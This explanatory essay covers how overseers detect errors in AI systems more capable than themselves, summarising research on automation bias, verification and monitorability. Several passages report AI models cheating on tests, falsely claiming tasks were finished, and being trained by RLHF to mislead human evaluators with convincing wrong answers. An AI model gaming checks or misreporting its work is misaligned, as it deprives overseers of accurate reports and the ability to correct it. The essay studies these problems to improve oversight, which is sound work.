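# How to detect errors in AI systems that outperform their overseers

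## What an error is and how overseers look for one

In the oversight of AI systems, error detection means finding the decisions and outputs that a system got wrong, if possible before they do harm. People have long checked one another's work. Editors read copy, senior doctors review junior doctors' diagnoses, and tax inspectors examine a share of each year's returns. In most of these cases, the checker knows at least as much as the person being checked. But some AI systems are right more often than anyone available to check them. These systems are still sometimes wrong, and the people responsible for them have to find mistakes that they might well have made themselves.

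Detecting errors is one part of oversight, and much of the rest depends on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper treats finding errors as more demanding than standing by to take over when a system breaks down. Whether it works depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseers are to recognise them, and whether the overseers can then respond effectively.

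### The treatment-approval system

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to rule on 1,000,000 requests for treatment a year. For each request, a doctor sends in the patient's file, and the system approves or refuses the treatment. Suppose also that one ruling in 1,000 is an error, and one in 100,000 is a grave error.

An error is a decision or output that is wrong by the standard the system is meant to meet, whether or not anyone notices. For a system that approves or refuses medical treatments, the standard might be that patients get the treatments they need and that the medical evidence supports. Refusing useful physiotherapy would then be an error. An error is grave if it causes serious harm that can't be undone. An example is refusing an urgent scan to a patient whose tumour then grows until a surgeon can no longer remove it.

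The insurer employs reviewers. A reviewer is a person or an AI model that examines single outputs for errors, and two numbers describe how good a reviewer is. The catch rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags; statisticians call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake. Think of a proofreader with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, working through a novel of 100,000 words that has 100 misprints in it. She marks 60 of the misprints. She also marks about 2,000 words that were perfectly all right, because 2% of a very large number of correct words is still a lot of words. The insurer's reviewers have the same two rates, and if they read every ruling their year looks like this:

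| In one year | Number |
|---|---|
| Rulings | 1,000,000 |
| Errors (1 in 1,000) | 1,000 |
| Grave errors, included in the line above (1 in 100,000) | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers flag (60%) | 600 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 400 |
| Correct rulings that reviewers flag (2% of 999,000) | 19,980 |

A real insurer would never see most of this table. It would see 20,580 flags, and it would have to work out the rest.

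### Bad luck, disagreement and concealment

An outcome is what happens after a decision, as distinct from how the decision looked at the time. If the system approves a routine operation that suits the patient and carries a small risk of death, the ruling is right even if the patient dies. Refusing a scan that the symptoms plainly called for is one of the 1,000 errors, even if the patient turns out to be healthy and nobody complains.

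People tend to judge a decision by its result, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes the usual test, in which subjects read about a physician who decided to operate. Some learn that the operation succeeded and others that the patient died, and all of them rate the decision. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment of this kind by Baron and Hershey, with 692 online participants instead of the original 20. As in the original, participants rated the same medical decisions lower when they ended badly. These participants were online volunteers reading short scenarios, not trained auditors, so the size of the effect in professional review remains an open question. Still, an overseer who already knows that a patient died may not read the case file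 neutrally.

The line between error and bad luck also depends on what the system could have known. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, not knowing that the line needs maintenance. They class this as a mistake. That seems right if the agent could have checked the maintenance record. If nobody had recorded the fault, the agent decided as well as anyone could have, and the failure lies with the record-keeping, or with whoever put the agent in charge of the grid without that information. Auditors have to settle such cases before they count errors, because two honest auditors who settle them differently will report different error rates for the same system.

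Disagreement with an expert doesn't prove an error either. Each flag in the table marks a case where a reviewer disagreed with the system, and the reviewer was wrong in 19,980 of the 20,580 cases. Counting every disagreement as an error would put the system's error rate at about 2%, about 20 times the true rate, and would still miss 400 real errors.

To tell who is right, an overseer needs a reference standard, which is the answer, test or later finding used to judge whether an output is right. In a school exam it is the answer key. For the insurer it could be the conclusion of a panel of specialists who spend a day on one file, or a biopsy result that arrives a month later. An expert's opinion can also serve as the reference standard if the expert is more reliable than the system on that kind of case, but this is in doubt when the system outperforms its overseers.

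The subject here is honest error. Deliberate concealment, in which a system gives an answer it knows to be wrong, is a separate problem that Shah and colleagues classify as misalignment.

### Three questions an overseer can ask

An overseer may want to know whether a particular ruling is wrong, how often the system is wrong, or whether it is getting worse. Answering one of these questions rarely answers another.

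A reviewer checks whether a particular ruling is wrong by examining that patient's file. If the reviewer objects in time, the insurer can reverse a refusal before it does damage. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, and their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a specific patient. Knowing that the system errs once in 1,000 rulings does little to help the reviewer decide whether this ruling is wrong.

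The insurer cannot work out how often the system is wrong from reviewers' flags alone. Suppose it investigates every flag and confirms 600 real errors. The system made 1,000 errors if the reviewers catch 60% of them, but 6,000 if they catch only 10%. The insurer has to know what share of errors its reviewers miss to tell which figure is right.

A performance audit avoids this problem. The auditor draws a random sample of rulings, including ones that nobody flagged, checks each carefully against the best available reference standard, and uses the share of errors in the sample to estimate the share in all rulings. A random sample of 10,000 rulings would contain about ten errors. The insurer can also estimate this share from outcomes by following up the patients it refused and counting how many later needed the treatment, though some of those cases will be bad luck rather than wrong rulings.

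The word "audit" has a second sense in writing on AI safety. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues use it for checking models for worrying behaviour before deployment, which they distinguish from monitoring models in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. A performance audit, by contrast, examines decisions that a working system has already made about real cases. Tests before deployment cannot fully replace it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers rely on evaluations in narrower settings because nobody can put a model into every situation it might encounter, and that how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations is an open research question. OpenAI was concerned with whether models behave as intended, which is broader than whether their answers are correct, but the same limitation applies to tests for plain mistakes.

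To learn whether the system is getting worse, the overseer needs at least two measurements, taken in the same way at different times. A rise in the number of flags is not enough evidence, since the reviewers may have become stricter. The error rate can also rise while the system stays unchanged, usually because of distribution shift, a change in the cases a system receives or in how those cases relate to the right answers. The cases change, for example, when a new drug comes onto the market and requests for it start to arrive. The right answers change when a large trial shows that an old drug does nothing for patients over seventy, so approvals that used to be correct are now errors.

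Gaube and colleagues treat this longer view as a separate layer, systemic oversight, in which developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system when it drifts. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. Senior radiologists audit diagnoses or look for problems in them, while clinical safety officers monitor drift. Some faults are visible only at this level. If the treatment-approval system refused slightly more requests from one group of patients than from another with the same needs, each refusal might look defensible by itself, and a reviewer reading one file at a time could miss the pattern for years.

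Overseers also look for anomalies, which are cases that are unusual compared with past cases. The system may rule correctly on an anomaly, such as a request for a patient with a very rare metabolic disease, and it may make an error on an ordinary case, such as by wrongly refusing a knee operation. Searching for anomalies therefore doesn't directly answer any of the three questions, but it can help overseers choose which files to read first, and a sudden run of strange cases may be an early sign of distribution shift.

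### From a sum to a body of research

All of these methods require a person or system to determine the right answer for at least some outputs. The difficulty varies greatly with the task.

Errors in a sum are easy to detect because anyone can redo it, and everyone who redoes it properly gets the same result. Errors in a medical diagnosis are harder to detect. Two competent radiologists can disagree about whether a head scan shows a bleed, but the patient either has one or doesn't, and a later scan or an operation may show which. It is much harder still to detect errors in a judgement about what a body of research shows, such as whether forty trials of a drug, of uneven quality and on different kinds of patient, justify prescribing it. Specialists who have read all forty may disagree, and the study that would settle the matter may take ten years or never happen.

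Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper on using AI agents for safety research. Crisp tasks have clear evaluation criteria: people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Examples include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. The sum is crisp, the verdict on forty trials is fuzzy, and the diagnosis falls somewhere between them.

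Bowkis and colleagues rate how fuzzy a task is separately from how hard it is to supervise. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can write down precisely what makes the answer correct, yet almost anyone can judge the answer at a glance. They call a task hard to supervise when human judgement about its outputs is systematically flawed. Asking more people helps a good deal when errors are random, but much less when they are systematic, because people then err in the same direction. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, so a poll of leading physicists in 1880 would have been a poor reference standard. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity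 in 1905.

A crisp task, where the answer is either right or wrong, can still be hard to check in practice. If a proof runs to several hundred pages, it may take a long time to find a reader who can tell whether it is correct.

Tests tend to use tasks that are easy to check, because somebody has to grade them. *benchmarking real work*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that this makes AI systems look more capable than they are. It reports, on evidence it calls anecdotal, that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. It names human grading as one gold standard for fuzzy work, such as asking a software project's maintainers whether they would accept a change that an AI wrote. Their judgment is a sensible reference standard as long as they understand the software better than the AI does.

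Researchers disagree about how much trouble honest AI mistakes will cause. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their safety plan because they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They point out that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They mean severe harm to humanity as a whole, which they admit is a very high bar. Errors at a health insurer that ruined ten lives a year would fall far short of it. Their case is also strongest for tasks like arithmetic, where a tester has the answer key. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research, where they argue that systems with no intention to deceive can make errors that survive careful human checking. Both groups could be right about different tasks.

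### Work that few people can check

By late 2026, more of what AI systems produced was beyond ordinary checking. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes AI as having already automated mathematics. It introduces a series of lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is more restrained about mathematics, describing regular and impressive breakthroughs, but it calls AI superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. Both are commentary, and "automated" is a strong word. Even on the more cautious account, a growing share of output needs a specialist to check it, and specialists are few and slow compared with the systems that produce it.

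AISI tracks a related property, monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can work out, from a system's actions, its outputs and whatever other evidence they have, what the system is doing and whether it is working as it should. AISI wants monitoring to detect mistakes, which it lists separately from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. The paper is mainly concerned with agents that do something undesirable, but a reviewer looking for an honest mistake uses much the same evidence.

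An overseer can meet one half of AISI's definition without meeting the other. If the treatment-approval system logs every document it opens, every guideline it applies and its reasons for each ruling, an overseer who reads the log can tell exactly what the system did. But if a ruling depended on the system's reading of forty drug trials, the same overseer may have no idea whether it was right.

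## Why errors can become harder to see as a system improves

As a system improves, it makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument most fully. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next AI system is safe to release. Researchers would combine the results into a safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new system is to be scheming against its developers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent tried to mislead anyone, because reviewers would find the agents' errors harder to spot than those of human researchers.

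They compare machines with people, but most of their reasons also apply when comparing older and newer versions of the same system. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others.

### Easy errors go first

Suppose an earlier version of the treatment-approval system got 1 ruling in 100 wrong, or 10,000 a year. Of these errors, 8,000 were obvious, such as approving penicillin for a patient whose file lists an allergy to it. The other 2,000 were subtle, such as approving a standard dose for a patient whose blood tests, read together over several years, show that her kidneys are slowly failing. The reviewers caught all the obvious errors and half of the subtle ones, so they missed 1,000, or 10% of the total.

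The developers then improved the system, starting with the errors that reviewers had reported. The new version makes 1,000 errors a year, of which 200 are obvious and 800 are subtle. The same reviewers, working just as well as before, miss 400 of the 1,000. Their catch rate has fallen from 90% to 60% because the developers have fixed most of the errors that the reviewers were good at catching.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that a stronger AI model's errors can be harder for other models to detect. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge each other's solutions without seeing the right answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder problems don't explain the drop,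 because the comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

When weak models made mistakes, they often contradicted themselves, which gave the judge something to notice. A strong model might instead overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues used another AI model to look for surface-level errors such as self-contradictions, and it found them in a smaller share of the stronger models' solutions.

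The judges in this experiment were AI models whose abilities stayed fixed. In practice reviewers can improve too, especially if they are AI models. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem-solvers were generally better judges, which suggests that an overseer could keep up by upgrading the reviewer whenever the system improves. But the advantage of a strong judge over a weak one shrank when the solutions came from strong models, because both judges missed most of the errors. An insurer that relies on doctors to review rulings would also struggle to upgrade its reviewers, because doctors don't become much more capable each time a developer releases a new model.

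### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. When raters notice an error, they give the output a low rating, and training makes errors of that kind rarer. But an output with an error they miss may be rated as highly as a correct one, so training does nothing to discourage the error. Training can even encourage an error if a confident wrong answer gets a better rating than a hesitant right one. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and they expect the remaining errors to be the ones human judges are least likely to catch.

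The best-known experiment on this, now mainly of historical interest, is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained two small language models and asked people to judge their outputs before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other using a reward model trained on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its task, because a pilot study had shown that people checking programs mostly wrote a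 few simple tests.

The human evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with experience of Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. Training raised their approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators also approved many more of the wrong ones:

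| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59% to about 35%. The evaluators did not try less hard, since those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

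In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in this experiment. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. They estimated that this happened in 86% to 88% of cases, based on another AI model's judgement of what the shortened passages contained. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

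Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the version that used general preferences, giving both models the full passages and switching to a newer language model that could handle the length. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They looked only briefly at the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

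*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document either. This is a poor defence, because the paper presented its training as standard practice and never mentioned the choice. But people often do have to judge answers without time to check them. If an insurer trained its system on ratings from doctors who had five minutes for a 200-page file, the doctors would often be rating how convincing a ruling sounded.

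The two studies together suggest that the effect of training a model on raters' approval depends on what the raters can see. When raters have the relevant facts and can use them, being right is a good way to earn approval, and training removes many errors. Even then, training does less to remove the errors that raters miss, so these could make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

Developers also train models on tasks with known answers, where a program, rather than a person, checks the result. This check exposes errors in the final answer, but a model can still reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

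More recent evidence is mostly informal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay, describes a safety researcher's experience of using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on long and difficult projects. His impression was that AI models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially when the work was hard to check. This is one person's experience, and he says his way of using the models probably brings out such problems. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

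Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Cheating and false claims go beyond honest error, but they also leave a reviewer with work that looks finished and isn't. Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they are concerned about harder tasks in future.

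### Mistakes that people would not make

Experienced reviewers know what mistakes people tend to make. A doctor who reviews junior colleagues' prescriptions looks for misplaced decimal points and mix-ups between drugs with similar names. An AI system may make errors that no one thinks to look for. The treatment-approval system might, for instance, refuse a clinic's requests because the clinic's letterhead contains the word "research", which the system associates with experimental treatments. A reviewer who studied only the medical evidence would not find the cause.

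Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety research. An agent sets up a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name may reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, which could spoil the result. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

The example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often reviewers miss such mistakes. Strange errors can also be easier to notice. The self-contradictions of weak models are unlike most human mistakes, and both people and AI judges caught them fairly well. Once someone notices the letterhead problem, the insurer can search its records for every clinic with "research" in its name.

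A reviewer whose mistakes differ from the system's also has an advantage in catching its errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, all six AI models tested were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. A doctor may overlook the letterhead, but unlike the system, she probably won't treat it as relevant. She is most likely to miss mistakes that don't show up in the parts of the file she normally reads.

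### Arguments that reviewers cannot follow

An AI system may make correct arguments that the people checking them can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that future AI research could rely on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that a system has learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers who can't follow arguments of this kind can't find the flaws in the incorrect ones.

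The claim that errors can become harder to see as a system improves is a prediction, and the closest experimental evidence comes from AI reviewers checking work that was too hard for them. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 80 recent mathematics competition problems and collected 200 solutions from three leading models of the time. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong, and 29 AI models tried to do the same. The weaker models accepted almost every step. Based on the scores, GPT-4.1 caught only about 14% of the wrong steps while accepting 98% of the right ones, whereas GPT-5, the best reviewer, caught at least 78% of the wrong steps. The models that caught the fewest errors were roughly the same ones that were least able to solve such problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may need to be able to solve problems at some minimum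 level to be useful.

A reviewer who can't follow a system's reasoning can say so. If a doctor on the insurer's panel can't follow the system's reasons for refusing an operation, she can decline to endorse the refusal, and the insurer will know that the ruling is unchecked. The drawback is that she will also decline to endorse some correct rulings. An error becomes invisible only if she approves the ruling anyway, perhaps because the system has usually been right before.

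Reviewers can also ask for an argument to be broken into smaller pieces. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but point out that some pieces will still require judgement. For example, to decide whether an experiment on one AI model is good evidence about another, a reviewer has to judge how similar the two models are, and experts may disagree about that.

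*Can we safely automate alignment research*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues for optimism on the grounds that people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science, and that much AI safety research is normal science. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this record depends largely on repetition, because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. This works better in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, than in psychology. They think it would work badly for a safety assessment, since the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

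### More work than reviewers can read

If a reviewing doctor spent ten minutes on each of the insurer's 1,000,000 rulings, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 full-time reviewers. An insurer might pay for that. If cheaper processing then led doctors to send in ten million requests, the insurer would need about 1,000 reviewers to give each ruling the same ten minutes. The original 100 could read only one file in ten, and if they caught 60% of the errors in those files, they would catch 6% of all errors. They could instead spend one minute on every file, but their catch rate would presumably fall.

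Careful checking can take much longer than ten minutes. Grading 200 solutions for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or over two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that wrote the solutions, needed at most about 15 minutes for each.

Reviewers can also check a sample instead of reading every output. A performance audit of 10,000 rulings estimates the error rate almost as well for ten million rulings as for one million, though it won't find individual errors outside the sample. AI reviewers can read everything, and their numbers can grow with the workload, so the argument from volume applies mostly to human reviewers. It applies to AI reviewers only to the extent that people still have to check them.

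A large volume of results causes a different problem when people have to draw one conclusion from them. Suppose ten papers each report that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the probability that all ten are wrong is about 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents will make such dependence between papers more common and harder to trace, because the agents share training data and methods and can produce so many papers. A reviewer could check each paper, find nothing wrong with how it was done, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

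### Is checking easier than producing?

A weaker reviewer can still supervise a stronger system on some tasks, because checking an answer can take less skill than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051. For much larger numbers, even the best computers can fail to find the factors, while the multiplication stays easy. A formal proof written so that a computer can check every step is also easy to verify, however long it took to find.

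Pandit and colleagues tested the reply on ordinary written proofs. They had three models check their own solutions and found that the models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. The comparison is fair, since a model that accepted every step would score the same on both measures. They conclude that reviewers may not need to be as capable as the systems they check. This is encouraging, but each model was checking work at its own level. An overseer whom the system outperforms is closer to the position of the weaker models that accepted nearly every step.

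Zhou and colleagues noticed that their AI judges tended to check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. As problems got harder, the judges' own solutions were more often wrong, which led them to reject correct work. On hard problems, 39% of rejections of correct work involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) separates false claims by how hard they are to detect. A false claim is easy to detect if it conflicts with something the checker can consult, such as a sum, a cited document or a formal specification. Detecting other false claims takes about as much expertise as producing the right answer.

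Forecasts are usually among the claims that are harder to check. If the treatment-approval system gives a patient a 30% chance of relapse within five years, the reviewer can't check that figure with a simple calculation. She has to make her own forecast, and if the system forecasts better than she does, she can learn little from a disagreement. In five years she will know whether this patient relapsed, but either outcome is compatible with a 30% chance.

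A strategy is even harder to judge. To evaluate a hospital's ten-year plan for cancer care, a reviewer has to imagine how other plans would have turned out, and she will never see the results of the plans the hospital rejected.

A reviewer can run a long computer program and prove that it has a flaw by finding one wrong result, but a thousand correct results don't prove that it has none. Imagine a program of 50,000 lines that calculates drug doses correctly except for patients born on 29 February. A tester who knows about the flaw can demonstrate it in seconds, but one who doesn't has to think of trying that date or understand the relevant code well enough to notice the mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI models to develop and check economic theory, makes the same point about proofs. If a checker tries to break a claim and fails, this shows only that those particular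 attempts failed.

Many real decisions have some parts that are easy to check and others that are hard. A reviewer can check in a minute whether a patient's file contains the scan that a guideline requires. Deciding whether this patient would do better without surgery may take a specialist, who may be less reliable than the system. Overseers can ask for outputs that are easier to check, such as rulings that cite the page of the file where each fact appears. The reviewer can then catch false statements about the file, but still has to judge whether the facts justify the ruling.

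### A larger share missed or more errors missed

Even if all these arguments are right, it doesn't follow that more errors get past reviewers. The two versions of the insurer's system show why:

| Per million rulings | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 10% | 40% |
| Errors missed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 9,000 | 600 |

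The share of errors that reviewers miss has quadrupled, but the number they miss has fallen by 60%. That number couldn't have risen in this example, because the newer version makes only 1,000 errors in total, as many as reviewers missed with the older version. The number of missed errors can rise only if the share missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, or if the system handles more cases. With ten million rulings a year, the newer version would produce 4,000 missed errors.

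Bowkis and colleagues say that AI-generated safety research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research does. This could happen if agents make errors about as often as human researchers do, but reviewers catch fewer of the agents' errors. It would be much less plausible if agents made a tenth as many errors. Neither the error rate nor the rate at which reviewers catch errors is known for research of this kind.

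The total harm from missed errors is their number multiplied by their average cost, so it also depends on how serious they are. Because the number has fallen from 1,000 to 400, total harm stays the same if the average cost rises by a factor of 2.5, and grows if the cost rises further. Suppose a missed error used to cost €2,000 on average, counting both the patient's losses and the insurer's, for a yearly total of €2 million. The newer version's missed errors would cost the same in total at €5,000 each, and €4 million at €10,000 each.

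An increase of that size is quite plausible, because organisations tend to give more important work to systems that have done well. The insurer might have started with physiotherapy and dental treatment, and later let the system rule on transplants and cancer drugs. Its records could make this look safer than it was, because the errors its reviewers caught fell by a factor of 15, from 9,000 to 600, while the errors that reached patients fell only by a factor of 2.5.

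## What human and AI reviewers catch and miss

The example assumes that the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of errors. Real catch rates vary, even for one person. A doctor may catch an error one day and miss the same error the next, depending on whether she has already seen the system's answer and how often she comes across errors.

### Following the system's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, and its clearest estimate of the size of the bias comes from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish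 the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

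Experience may protect people better against AI errors on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63% of one group of scans as unremarkable. When an AI system wrongly marked aneurysms on those scans, the figure fell to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases, though each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings.

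A system can also mislead people by leaving an error unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that the insurer's reviewers might read other rulings less carefully if they had a tool that highlighted doubtful ones.

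People respond to human advice in much the same way. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Some of this deference is sensible. Agreeing with a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 is very likely to be correct in any single case, but a reviewer who always agrees catches none of the system's errors.

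### A heart-sound system that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would notice an AI system failing. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors.

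Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four sets of ten. Half the sounds in each set were abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that nine were right in the first set, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last set they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

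Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they receive advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help participants overrule the AI when it was wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last, where the people who had answered first scored 52% and the others scored 65%. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm. But 52% is barely better than chance, and these participants' unaided answers had not become significantly worse during the session, so some of them must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

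Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed one. In the last set, every recommendation was wrong, so anyone who reversed them all would have scored 100%.

Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Those who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard about the 96% accuracy doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

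The experiment was artificial. Participants worked in a laboratory without a patient or other clinical information. The AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, so the researchers can't separate the effect of its errors from the effects of the order or the mismatched pictures. A doctor seeing a patient has more evidence that could expose a wrong recommendation. But she may also be tired and in a hurry, and a real fault may be much harder to notice than ten wrong answers in a row.

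### Two tests of a useful review

Schlicker and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether a person working with the AI does better than the AI alone, and at least no worse than the person would without it. Their participants did worse than the AI when it was good, and worse than people working without it when it was bad.

If a system outperforms its overseers, the comparison with the AI alone is harder for reviewed rulings to pass. It also matters more to the insurer, because patients would be better off without the reviewers' overrides if reviewed rulings are worse than unreviewed ones.

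In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 online participants who knew little about the subjects involved. Each participant answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. Participants got 55% right by themselves and 71% after discussing the questions with a chatbot. But the researchers had chosen questions on which the chatbot was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to accept its answer every time.

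In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions. They saw an AI model's answer to each question and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The model was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% when the model also suggested what to look up. Together they spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had agreed with the model every time. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes.

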